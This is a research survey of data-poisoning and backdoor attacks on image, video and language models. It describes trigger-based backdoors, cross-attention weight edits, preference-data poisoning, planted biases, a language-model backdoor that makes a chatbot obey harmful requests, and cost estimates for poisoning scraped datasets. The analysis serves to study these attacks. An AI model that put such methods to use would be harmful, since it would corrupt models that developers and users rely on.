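The paper's title comes from a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned with 10% poison.

| Version | Copies, Pokémon | Copies, Midjourney pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

Wang, Shen and colleagues attribute the rise to models getting better at following long prompts, which also makes them better at reassembling the protected picture. The trigger prompt describes about five elements for one picture, and a weak model may leave some out or blend them badly. Versions 1.1 to 1.4 each had more training than the one before. Version 1.5 did slightly worse than 1.4, consistent with an earlier benchmark that also rated it slightly lower.

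The difference between version 1.1 and version 1.3 is large enough to take seriously. The differences among the last three versions are small for an experiment with 20 targets per setting, so the dip at version 1.5 is weak support for the theory. All five versions share one design, so the result may not apply to newer models. In the logo experiments, FLUX drew the logo in 24% of its pictures after training on the fully poisoned Midjourney set, compared with 45% for SDXL. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly because the models differ in design and resolution. Their attack also doesn't require a model to combine separate elements. It is therefore safer to conclude that a model's skill at combining elements helps attacks that rely on that skill than to conclude that stronger models are easier to poison in general.

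### Bias that depends on two ordinary words

Poisoning can also change how a model depicts people. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) poisoned models so that a prompt with both "president" and "writing" tended to produce a bald president in a red tie. The picture still shows a president writing, as the user asked. The same method could put a Nike T-shirt on a boy whenever a prompt mentions a boy eating.

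The researchers used GPT-4 to write prompts that contained both trigger words and the bias, and Midjourney to generate the images. They removed the bias from the captions, so that a picture of a bald president in a red tie had a caption about a president writing. About 80% of the pairs had a CLIP match score of at least 0.3, the threshold used for LAION-400M, and the researchers discarded the rest. Making 400 poisoned samples cost about $13 to $18. They also trained the model on ordinary pictures for each trigger word alone, to teach it to show the bias only when both words appeared together.

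A realistic test used 300 varied prompts for each pair of words, with 20 pictures generated from each prompt. A vision-language model judged whether the bias was present. On 500 pictures, its judgements matched people's 98% of the time for the doctor's skin colour and 90% for Einstein's hat.

| Words in the prompt | Bias | Model | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, with a red tie | SDXL | 12% | 65% |
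| Chinese, eating | old person | SDXL | 44% | 69% |
| professor, cinematic | woman | SDXL | 9% | 69% |
| president, writing | yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 14% | 50% |
| doctor, reading | dark skin | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18% | 81% |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 7% | 47% |

When the researchers used one simple prompt for each bias instead, such as "a photo of a doctor reading a book", the rates were between 74% and 100%. The lower rates in the table are a better guide to what users would see. They may also suit the attacker, because people are more likely to notice a bias that appears every time.

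The biases also appeared in prompts with only one of the two words. For "professor" or "cinematic" alone, the average rate of female professors rose from 15% to 49%, and for "doctor" or "reading" alone, the rate of dark-skinned doctors rose from 13% to 33%. A careful user might therefore notice the change without finding the right pair. An auditor testing every pair from a list of 1,000 words would have to check almost 500,000 pairs. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding and reducing such planted biases.

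Naseh and colleagues then mixed the samples into larger datasets. Even when only 400 of 200,000 samples (0.2%) were poisoned, the model was still clearly more biased than a clean one in the cases they tested. This share doesn't include the ordinary pictures that taught the model to ignore either trigger word on its own. There were 400 of these for each word, so an attacker who also had to provide them would need to supply 0.6% of the dataset. Further training on up to 50,000 clean samples reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

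The attacker in this experiment can add samples and knows what type of model the developer uses, but doesn't control the training. Naseh and colleagues explicitly include attackers who publish samples online and wait for a crawler to collect them. This could work against a model trained on alt text. If the captions are machine-written, the result would depend largely on what they mention. A caption as long as Lens's would probably include the bald head and the red tie, so the model would learn to draw them when a prompt asks for them. Biases in a doctor's skin colour or the colour of a wall would be more likely to survive, because a captioner might leave those details out.

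### Biasing the model through human preferences

An attacker can also plant a bias through preference training, after the model has learned from captioned pictures. Preference training weakened an earlier poisoning in one of Duan and colleagues' experiments, but their BadReward attack poisons the preference data.

In one common form of this training, people compare two pictures for the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. For a prompt $p$, a preferred picture $x_w$ and a rejected picture $x_l$, the reward model $r_\phi$ minimises

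$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(p,x_w)-r_\phi(p,x_l)\bigr)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, so the loss is small when the preferred picture gets a much higher score. The developer then trains the generator to produce pictures that score well.

For example, an attacker who wants the model to draw bald men for "CEO" takes a good picture of a CEO with hair and adds a perturbation that shifts its features in the reward model's image encoder towards those of a bald CEO. The attacker submits this picture together with a clearly worse one. Annotators honestly choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to associate baldness with a high score. Each further round of training against the reward model then pushes the generator towards drawing bald CEOs.

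Duan and colleagues used a public set of 44,900 comparisons, and poisoned comparisons made up 2% of the data, or roughly 900. They tested the same six goals as in their Nightshade experiments, on two reward models. Depending on the goal, the reward models scored a picture with the attacker's feature higher between 8% and 56% of the time before the poisoning, and between 88% and 100% of the time afterwards. The resulting generators showed the attacker's feature in up to 97% of pictures.

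For this attack, the attacker must be able to submit pictures for comparison and have a copy of the reward model's image encoder, so publishing a web page is not enough. If the generator is trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, the attacker needs the generator's own image encoder instead. Reward models often use openly released encoders such as CLIP, so getting a copy may be easy. It is less certain that outsiders can submit pictures, and Duan and colleagues describe this access as an assumption of their attack.

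### Backdoors that need control of the model

Most research on triggers assumes that the attacker trains the model or uploads a tampered one. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues built three kinds of backdoor into Stable Diffusion 1.4. One is the dog-to-cat backdoor, another adds a fixed patch to a corner of the picture, and the third changes the picture's style, for example to an oil painting. Their standard trigger was a zero-width space, an invisible character that the text encoder still processes.

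Classifiers trained to recognise each effect found the patch in 89% to 99% of triggered pictures, the replaced object in 66% to 73% and the new style in 60% to 76%. Without the trigger, image quality barely changed. The clean model had an FID score of 12.97, and the backdoored models scored between 12.75 and 13.44. The object backdoor also worked for related words. With the trigger, "puppy" produced a kitten, although the researchers hadn't used "puppy" in training.

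The object and style backdoors depend on a changed loss, which someone who only publishes pictures can't impose. The patch backdoor, the simplest of the three, also worked with the ordinary loss on patched pictures with the trigger in their captions, so data alone might be enough for it. However, it worked less well this way and did more damage to normal output. Such a backdoor was also harder to hide when the trigger was made of common words. With "I love diffusion" as the trigger, ordinary training made the patch appear for prompts containing only some of these words, and Zhai and colleagues had to change the training procedure to stop this. Naseh and colleagues saw similar leakage despite their extra clean samples.

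Other backdoors change different parts of the model. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) examines backdoors that make a model draw McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola products for "burger", "coffee" and "drink". The attacker plants them in the text encoder or the image generator. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further methods. Rickrolling the Artist retrains only the text encoder, so that a prompt with the trigger produces nearly the same vectors as the attacker's chosen prompt. EvilEdit directly changes the matrices that connect text to image and needs no training data.

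All of these attacks use a particular word or character as the trigger, which a defender could find by trying many candidates. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a meaning instead. The trigger combines a subject, an action, an object and a scene, and any sentence that expresses the combination activates the backdoor.

They do this by editing two matrices in the cross-attention layers. $W_k$ turns the text vectors into keys and $W_v$ turns them into values. Apart from weighting factors, the editing minimises

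$$\sum_i \left( \lVert W_k c_i - W_k^{\text{clean}} c^{*} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_v c_i - W_v^{\text{clean}} c^{*} \rVert_2^2 \right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the encoded form of the $i$-th paraphrase of the trigger, $c^{*}$ is the encoded form of the prompt the attacker wants the model to follow instead, and "clean" marks the original matrices. After the edit, every paraphrase gives the image generator nearly the same information as the attacker's prompt. Another term in the loss keeps the model's response to fragments of the trigger unchanged, so that a fragment alone doesn't activate the backdoor. The attack worked 100% of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests and evaded most existing detectors. However, they edit the weights directly, so their result doesn't show what someone could achieve with web content.

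*Awakening the Hydra*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, studies many backdoors in one model. People often fine-tune a downloaded model and upload the result for others to modify, so several attackers could tamper with it one after another. Ding and colleagues had found that poisoning hundreds of concepts makes a model break down. Wang, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving each source concept its own rare trigger word. Their program searches for words that move the source towards the target without disturbing other concepts. They also train on clean pictures with a trigger added to the caption, so that the trigger has no effect outside its assigned concept.

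In the main test, eight simulated attackers took turns fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 until it held 500 pairs of source and target concepts. Triggered prompts still produced the target 95% of the time, as scored by CLIP. Clean prompts produced the right picture 93% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model and 57% when the attackers used Nightshade instead.

Hydra's result suggests that contradictions in the training data contribute more to model collapse than the number of planted associations does. Nightshade changes what "dog" means in every prompt, so its samples contradict the clean ones, whereas a rare trigger lets the model keep both meanings. But Hydra also retrains the text encoder and uses extra loss terms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the triggers. The attacker must also control the model's weights, which makes Hydra a threat to people who download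 models from strangers.

### Poisoning CLIP as a way into a generator

Someone without access to a generator might try to poison the CLIP model it uses to read prompts. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) tests an attack that adds misleading text to CLIP's training data. The attack succeeded 95.83% of the time on the CC-3M dataset, compared with 62.5% for an earlier method, and 91.67% of the time on a second, noisier dataset. The CC-3M percentages would fit 23 and 15 successes out of 24, so the test may have been small.

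These figures measure CLIP's own errors. The poison would also have to carry over to a generator to affect its pictures. Rickrolling the Artist makes this plausible, because replacing a clean generator's CLIP text encoder with a tampered one is enough to create a backdoor. But that generator had already been trained with the original encoder. If a developer trained a generator with a poisoned CLIP from the start, correctly captioned pictures could teach it to draw the right thing even from distorted text vectors.

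Attackers also have limited opportunity to poison CLIP. An attacker who starts now can't poison a CLIP model that OpenAI trained in 2021, and developers who reuse that model don't repeat its training. Some newer generators, including Lens, process prompts with a language model instead of CLIP. A newly trained, poisoned CLIP might do more harm as a filter, where its scores determine which pictures a generator learns from, or as part of a reward model, where they determine which outputs the generator learns to favour.

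### Access and results compared

The studies define success differently, so the last column can't rank the attacks. Those that need only data come first.

| Study | Aim | Attacker's access | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Logo in any picture | Images in a shared dataset | 25% to 100% | Logo in 11% to 45% of pictures (Midjourney set) |
| Jang and colleagues | Logo when the prompt mentions a backpack | Images in a shared dataset | 5% | Logo in 49% of pictures |
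| Wang, Shen and colleagues | Copy of a protected picture | Images and captions | 10%; 0.2% | 33% to 48% copies; 1.1% copies |
| Naseh and colleagues | Bias when two ordinary words occur together | Images and captions; knows the type of model | 400 samples | Bias in 47% to 81% of pictures, against 7% to 44% before |
| Duan and colleagues | Bias through preference training | Submits pictures for comparison; has the image encoder | 2% of preference data | Feature in up to 97% of pictures |
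| Zhai and colleagues | Patch, object or style after a trigger | Controls training and the loss | No comparable share | 60% to 99% success |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Many concept backdoors in one model | Fine-tunes the generator and text encoder | 500 concept pairs | About 95% success |
| Chen and colleagues | Backdoor triggered by a meaning | Edits the weights | None | 100% success |

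## How many poisoned samples an attack needs as datasets grow

In experiments so far, researchers have poisoned generators while training them on at most about a million captioned pictures. Commercial generators train on hundreds of millions or billions. If 100 poisoned samples are enough in a dataset of any size, a larger dataset only gives an attacker more places to plant them. If the poison has to make up a fixed share of the data, an attack that takes 100 samples in a dataset of 100,000 would take a million in a dataset of a billion. The poison might instead have to make up a fixed share of the pictures captioned with a particular word, which would make common words much harder to attack than rare ones.

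When Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch, the Nightshade attack needed poisoned samples equal to about 2% of the number of clean images related to the attacked concept. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in language models of very different sizes with about 250 documents each. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found that an image generator's unsafe output followed the share of unsafe images in its training data rather than their number.

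| Study | Model | Planted material | What the effect followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Image generator, 1 million pairs | Perturbed pictures attacking an ordinary word | Share of the concept's clean pictures, about 2% |
| Souly and colleagues | Language models, 6 to 260 billion tokens of text | Documents with a rare trigger | Number of documents, about 250 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Image generator, 100,000 to 8 million pictures | Unsafe pictures, no attack | Share of all the pictures |

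### Clean pictures of the attacked concept

Shan and colleagues added increasing numbers of clean images related to the attacked concept to the training set of their small generator. For each amount, they found how many Nightshade samples the attack needed to succeed more than 90% of the time, as classified by CLIP. That number rose linearly with the number of related clean images and averaged 2% of it. Because the added images all concerned one concept, the result is good evidence that the amount of data for a concept matters more than the size of the whole dataset.

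But 2% can't be a general rule. The average concept in this model had 2,260 related clean pictures. Two percent of that is 45, yet 50 poisoned samples gave a success rate of only 70% to 80%. Concepts with little clean data must need more than 2%.

The 2% figure fits the results for updates to finished models even worse. Those models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pictures. At 2%, an attacker would need about 20,000 poisoned pictures, but about 100 were enough. If we count only the 160 or so related pictures in the update, 2% is about three, which is far too few to change what a model generates for a word.

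A formula with a minimum and a share would fit all of this:

$$m \approx m_0 + k\,n$$

Here $m$ is the number of poisoned samples needed and $n$ is the number of clean pictures of the concept in the current round of training. The minimum $m_0$ is the number needed with no clean pictures, and $k$ is the number of extra poisoned samples needed per clean picture. With $m_0$ at 100 and $k$ at 0.02, the formula gives about 145 samples for the average concept in the model trained from scratch and about 103 for an update. Both are roughly what Shan and colleagues observed, but they didn't propose this formula, which is an untested guess based on a handful of numbers.

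### Backdoors in language models of different sizes

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text, to separate the effect of more clean data from that of a larger model.

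The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

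The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share needed fell more than 20-fold while the number stayed the same.

The pattern also held for a different backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training this model from its halfway point, with 0.1% to 5% of the samples poisoned. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, whatever their share. Poisoned samples were less effective when many of them fell in the same training step. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, which would explain a minimum like $m_0$.

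They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chatbot, to obey harmful requests when given a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed. Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

None of these triggers was an ordinary word that the model also had to use normally. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training before a release, or whether more complicated behaviour takes more samples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

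### Unsafe pictures in a controlled experiment

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether unsafe pictures in the training data cause unsafe output, and whether their number or their share matters, by training the same generator repeatedly on different data mixtures. The generator had 1.2 billion parameters, used flow matching, and processed prompts with a frozen text encoder. Each run lasted 100,000 steps with 256 pictures per step.

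The 7.94 million pictures came from three public collections of AI-generated images. A vision-language model called LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Its categories include violence, nudity, hate, weapons and self-harm. The researchers then removed or duplicated unsafe pictures, or drew smaller subsets.

| Training set | Pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures, with copies | Unsafe output |
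|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| Unsafe pictures removed | 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| Unsafe pictures copied | 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| Unsafe pictures copied more often | 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| Random subset | 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| Small random subset | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| Subset with all the unsafe pictures | 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

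For the last column, the researchers generated 10,000 pictures with each model, using 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe content and 1,000 harmless ones. They then classified the pictures with LlavaGuard. Three other safety classifiers gave different absolute rates but much the same pattern.

Two comparisons separate the effect of the number of unsafe pictures from the effect of their share. The original collection and the random subset of a million pictures have the same unsafe share but very different numbers of unsafe pictures. Their rates, 20.6% and 21.5%, differ by no more than the normal variation between runs. The subset with all the unsafe pictures has the same 96,000 as the original collection but in a larger share, and its rate is higher, at 26.2%. With only 100,000 pictures, the rate rose to 23.5% although just 1,200 were unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that so little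 variety makes the model worse in general.

The effect levels off quickly. Raising the share of unsafe pictures from 0% to 1.2% added about 4 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A model three times as large gave nearly the same rates.

This experiment was not a poisoning attack, because the unsafe pictures kept their normal captions and nobody chose a false association to plant. On harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was classified as unsafe whichever training set was used, which is no more than the classifier's own errors would produce. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model produces unsafe images when a user tries to get them. An attacker who wants "dog" to produce cats has to change the output for ordinary prompts, which did not happen here.

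Unsafe training pictures also account for only part of the unsafe output. Even after every picture flagged by any of four classifiers was removed, 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. Nor does a type of picture's share of the data determine how much the model learns from it. In the original collection, weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures but added only 0.8 percentage points to the unsafe output, while nudity made up 27.9% and added 1.8.

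### Number of pictures or number of encounters

Some of the disagreement with Souly and colleagues comes from how long the models trained. Their language models trained longer on larger datasets, so each model processed the poisoned documents about the same number of times. Friedrich and colleagues kept training fixed at 25.6 million picture views (100,000 steps of 256 pictures), which averages about three views per picture for the original collection and about 26 for the million-picture subsets.

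Both runs in the second comparison included 96,000 unsafe pictures, but the model encountered unsafe pictures about 310,000 times in one run and 2.5 million times in the other. In the first comparison, where the shares of unsafe pictures were equal, it encountered them about 310,000 times in each run. A rule based on the number of encounters would therefore predict these results just as well as a rule based on the share.

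Friedrich and colleagues recognised this problem and trained one more model with 0.6% unsafe pictures for twice as long. Doubling its exposure to unsafe pictures had almost no effect on its unsafe output, which was 18.4% after 100,000 steps and 18.8% after 200,000. The most direct comparison is between this model after 200,000 steps and the 1.2% model after 100,000, because each had been trained on unsafe pictures about 310,000 times. On the same 4,000 prompts, the 0.6% model's rate was 18.8% and the 1.2% model's was 20.0%.

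That suggests the share of unsafe pictures matters more than their count, but the gap is small given a standard error of about 0.6 points on each figure, and there was only one run at 0.6%. Better evidence is that the rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% at every later check, as if the model had settled into a balance between the safe and unsafe pictures. If the count were what mattered, the rate should have kept rising as the model saw more unsafe pictures. The count could still matter early in training, when a model is first learning something, and the share once it has settled.

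### Competition from clean data

The studies also differ in their triggers. Clean text contains almost no examples of what should follow a rare trigger, so adding another 100 billion tokens of it doesn't counteract the poisoned documents. But a larger image dataset contains more pictures of dogs, and each correctly captioned one counteracts the poisoned samples that link "dog" to cats. In the formula above, $n$ stays near zero for the rare trigger but grows with the dataset for the common word.

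The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues is consistent with this but didn't test it. Their data included harmful requests without the trigger, which the model had to refuse. These requests were the closest thing to clean data that competes with the backdoor, and the researchers always used as many of them as poisoned samples. Only the unrelated, harmless data grew, from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, so the result can't be extended to cases where the competing data grows too.

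In the logo experiments on image generators by Jang and colleagues, a dataset with 5% poisoned samples and a phrase that appeared only in their captions worked slightly better than a fully poisoned dataset without such a phrase. In the attack by Wang, Shen and colleagues, a fixed number of poisoned samples was not enough. The same amount of poison reproduced a protected picture far less often as the number of clean pictures increased, which suggests that clean data diluted the poison. Their trigger was a list of ordinary phrases, which clean captions may also contain.

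The results of *No Safe Dose* are harder to explain. Correctly captioned pictures of landscapes and violence don't contradict each other, so by this reasoning the number of unsafe pictures should have mattered more than it did. The fixed length of training may be the reason, or all the pictures may compete for the model's limited capacity even when they don't contradict each other.

None of these studies compared attacks on an invented word and a common one, such as "dog", by training image generators on larger and larger datasets with a fixed number of poisoned samples. In such a test, training length would have to grow with the dataset for both words. If competition is the explanation, attacks should remain equally successful for the invented word and become less successful for "dog".

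### A theory with two regimes

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect poisoning to behave differently when clean data is scarce than when it is plentiful. Its model is a simple regression in which each training sample carries information about one of many features. A share $\varepsilon$ of the samples is poisoned, and the learner caps each sample's influence at $\tau$. A high cap preserves the information in rare, extreme samples but lets a poisoned sample do more harm.

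If each feature has only a few clean samples, a single poisoned one can dominate it. A few features then have large errors, and the rest have none. The extra error on clean data is

$$K\tau^{-q} + C\,\varepsilon\,\tau^{2}$$

where $K$ and $C$ are constants and $q$ is larger when extreme samples are rarer. The first term is the information lost to the cap, and the second is the harm from poison. With plentiful clean data, every feature has many samples of both kinds, so the poison is diluted before it has an effect. Apart from a constant factor, the extra error becomes

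$$\left(A\,\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\,\varepsilon\,\tau\right)^{2}$$

With the best cap in each case, the error grows as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ when data is scarce and as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ when it is plentiful. For $q=2$, these are $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\varepsilon$, so reducing the share of poison $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 would reduce the error by a factor of 10 with scarce data and 100 with plentiful data. Simulations of the model matched both predictions, and the exponent moved gradually from one to the other as the number of samples per feature changed.

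The same model shows what happens when an attacker concentrates on one feature, which is closer to poisoning a single word. Suppose the feature has $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned samples, all with equal weight (a simplification that Halder and colleagues don't make). If each poisoned sample pulls the estimate towards an error of size $s$, their equations give a total error of

$$s\,\frac{m}{n+m}$$

One poisoned sample is enough when no clean samples contain the targeted feature ($n = 0$), as with a rare trigger, however large the rest of the dataset is. When many clean samples contain the feature (large $n$), as with a common word, only the poison's share of the samples with that feature matters.

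The regression only partly matches the experiments, though. In practice, one sample is never enough, because real models learn gradually, and even 100 documents failed. In the regression, a 2% share of poisoned samples would move the estimate only 2% of the way, but Nightshade succeeded over 90% of the time at about that share. The regression leaves out the consistency that makes Nightshade's samples so efficient.

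Halder and colleagues measured how much worse a model gets on clean data, in both their theory and their language-model runs. That outcome is closer to the general breakdown of a heavily poisoned generator than to a targeted attack that makes it draw cats for "dog". They trained no image generators, and they used more poison than studies of targeted attacks do. They also say that the link between the regression and real language models rests on assumptions that still need proof.

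### The arithmetic for a common word

Shan and colleagues report that "dog" appears in 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic captions. The table below applies different rules to that word. The figures are calculations, not results from any of the studies, and they count only captions containing the word itself, not "puppy" or other related words.

| Pictures in the training round | Clean dog pictures | Fixed number | 100 plus 2% of the clean dog pictures | As many as the clean dog pictures |
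|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 102 | 100 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 100 | 20,100 | 1 million |

For an update of 100,000 pictures, all three rules give about 100 poisoned samples. Shan and colleagues describe an update of this size in their main text, so their success with 100 samples can't show which rule is right. Their result is also less impressive than it sounds, because 100 poisoned samples would equal the number of clean dog pictures in the update. For an update of 10 million pictures, the rules' estimates differ by up to a factor of 100.

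The middle rule is the best guess for a large generator trained from scratch, since it rests on the only experiment that varied the number of clean pictures of a concept. But that experiment used a model trained on about a million pairs, and extending its straight line to a billion is a large extrapolation. If the line holds, an attack would need 20,000 samples, which an organised group could produce. Shan and colleagues needed 94 seconds per picture on one graphics card, so computing 20,000 at that rate would take about 22 days.

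Getting the poisoned samples into the dataset would be harder. At the prices Carlini and colleagues found, $1,000 bought domains hosting at least 230,000 of the pictures in LAION-2B-en. If 0.1% of those had "dog" in the caption, the buyer would control about 230 such pictures. Choosing domains with many dog pictures, such as breeders' old websites, could raise that number, but probably not a hundredfold. An attack on a rare word would need far fewer samples.

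The captioner study by Wu and colleagues also used a much larger share of poison than its sample counts suggest. Poison made up 25% of the fine-tuning data, so even a word that appeared in 1% of the clean captions would have had only about 94 clean pictures and 125 poisoned ones. When they trained a model from scratch with 500 poisoned samples per concept, poison still made up 2.5% of the data. Neither experiment shows that 125 or 500 mislabelled pictures would be enough in a dataset of a billion pictures, where the same word could have 10 million clean ones.

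### Prompts in other languages

The number of poisoned samples an attack needs also depends on the language of the prompt. Kakebayashi and Mori, in *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL on 100,000 clean pairs and up to 1,000 dirty-label samples with English captions. They attacked four concepts, with substitutions such as cats for dogs and cars for aeroplanes. They then translated the test prompts into nine other languages and used CLIP to classify 1,000 images for each setting. CLIP's labels matched human judgement 91.2% of the time.

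On Stable Diffusion 2, the attack worked better in all nine languages than in English. With 250 poisoned samples, it succeeded more than half the time for prompts in Indonesian and Japanese. On SDXL, Spanish and Portuguese were close to English, but Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish were still much easier to attack. An attacker who writes only English captions can therefore do the most harm to users of other languages.

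Languages with fewer captions in the original training data tended to be easier to attack, as expected if clean data competes with poisoned samples, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant ($r=-0.388$, $p=0.303$). Distance from English, which Kakebayashi and Mori measured from grammar, geography and language family, was a much better predictor ($r=0.858$, $p=0.003$). With nine languages, the first result can't rule out a role for the amount of data, but it suggests that competition from clean data isn't the whole explanation.

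The text encoder seems to be the weak point. Both generators use CLIP text encoders trained mostly on English, which place "dog" near its French translation but put Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish prompts in separate clusters. The generator's link between an Indonesian word and the right picture is probably already weak, so fewer poisoned samples are needed to change it.

Kakebayashi and Mori trained Stable Diffusion 2's text encoder on a million extra samples each for Indonesian and Japanese. An attack with 100 poisoned samples then worked on 0.8% of Indonesian prompts, down from 29.8%, and on 1.2% of Japanese prompts, down from 24.9%. Both rates are close to the rate for English. Training only the denoising network on the Indonesian samples left the Indonesian rate at 15.6%. The extra pictures were the same in both cases, so how well the model had learned the word evidently mattered more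 than how many clean examples it was trained on.

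## Poisoning video generators

A video clip can train a model to reproduce something false even if every frame looks ordinary. For example, someone could edit a street scene so that a cyclist is there in one second and gone in the next. A model trained on many such clips could learn that cyclists vanish. Still images can't have this effect because it depends on the order of the frames.

A video prompt also leaves many more details unspecified than an image prompt. If a user asks for a woman talking to the camera, the model has to generate the room behind her and any changes in it over several seconds. The logo and bias attacks on image generators exploited such unspecified details.

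Video generators are harder to poison in some ways, because software cuts the training videos into clips and usually writes the captions. In *VidGen-1M* (2024), an open dataset of a million clips, the machine-written captions average 89.2 words and describe movement as well as objects. But an attacker may not need clips, because many video generators start out as image generators or also train on still images.

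### Hidden content that unfolds over time

Wang and colleagues designed BadVideo, a backdoor that adds unwanted content to a video when the prompt contains a trigger. They tested three kinds of content. The first splits an offensive word across frames, so that a viewer reads the whole word although no single frame contains it. The second changes objects in the background. For example, a man loads strawberries into a car, as the prompt asked, while a billboard behind him changes from a political message to an insult. The third changes the style, so that a calm scene gradually becomes disturbing. Moderation software that checks one frame at a time can miss content spread across frames.

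A language model rewrote an ordinary caption into two, one for the first frame of the poisoned clip and one for the last. An image generator drew the first frame and edited it to produce the last, and a video generator filled in the frames between them. Each clip took about 38 seconds on one graphics processor, so 200 clips cost about $6.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two open video generators on 1,000 captioned clips, 200 of them poisoned. LaVie has 3 billion parameters and extends the convolutional design of older image generators to video. Open-Sora 1.2 is a transformer with 1.1 billion parameters. A vision-language model checked all the frames of each generated clip for the hidden content, and volunteers judged 100 clips. The table also shows Fréchet video distance (FVD), the video version of FID, for prompts without the trigger, where lower values are better.

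| Model | Hidden content | Success, judged by software | Success, judged by people | FVD without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 0% | 327 |
| LaVie | Split across frames | 84.3% | 92.3% | 353 |
| LaVie | Changing objects | 86.5% | 91.6% | 342 |
| LaVie | Changing style | 88.2% | 90.2% | 320 |
| Open-Sora | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 0% | 311 |
| Open-Sora | Split across frames | 80.5% | 79.5% | 355 |
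| Open-Sora | Changing objects | 81.6% | 83.3% | 358 |
| Open-Sora | Changing style | 96.4% | 93.5% | 312 |

The style backdoor did almost no harm to ordinary output. The other two made it somewhat worse, and on Open-Sora they left it worse than before fine-tuning, when the model had scored 342. Scores for how well clips matched their prompts hardly changed. A customer without a cleanly fine-tuned copy to compare against would probably accept any of these models.

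Triggered clips followed the prompt less well, especially on Open-Sora. The vision-language model found the requested content in 90% of clips from Open-Sora fine-tuned on clean data, but in only 71% to 75% of those with hidden content. A user might therefore notice a problem without spotting the insult on the billboard.

The attacker runs the fine-tuning in these experiments and chooses how often the model trains on each clip, so the results aren't evidence that someone could poison a video generator through the web. Wang and colleagues trained for 200 passes, which exposed the model to the 200 poisoned clips 40,000 times. A web attacker also couldn't poison 20% of the pretraining data. For the attack to work, the trigger has to be in the training caption, and a captioner would normally leave it out.

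### Camera movements as a trigger

In some newer, interactive video generators, the user steers a camera through a scene and the model generates the next stretch of video in response. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of steering commands as the trigger. When the user moves straight ahead, turns left, moves straight ahead again and turns right, the video freezes and stops responding to all further commands.

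They tested this on Astra, an interactive model built on a small version of Alibaba's video generator Wan2.1. In the poisoned samples, they inserted the four movements into the recorded camera path and replaced everything afterwards with a still frame. They then fine-tuned the model with the loss

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{benign}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

Here $L_{\text{benign}}$ is the usual error on ordinary clips and $L_{\text{poisoned}}$ is the error on poisoned ones. The weight $\lambda$ was 3, so an error on a poisoned clip counted three times as much. The attacker therefore controls both the loss and the data, then uploads the finished model for others to download. Poisoned samples made up 37.5% of the training data, which was based on only 100 clips.

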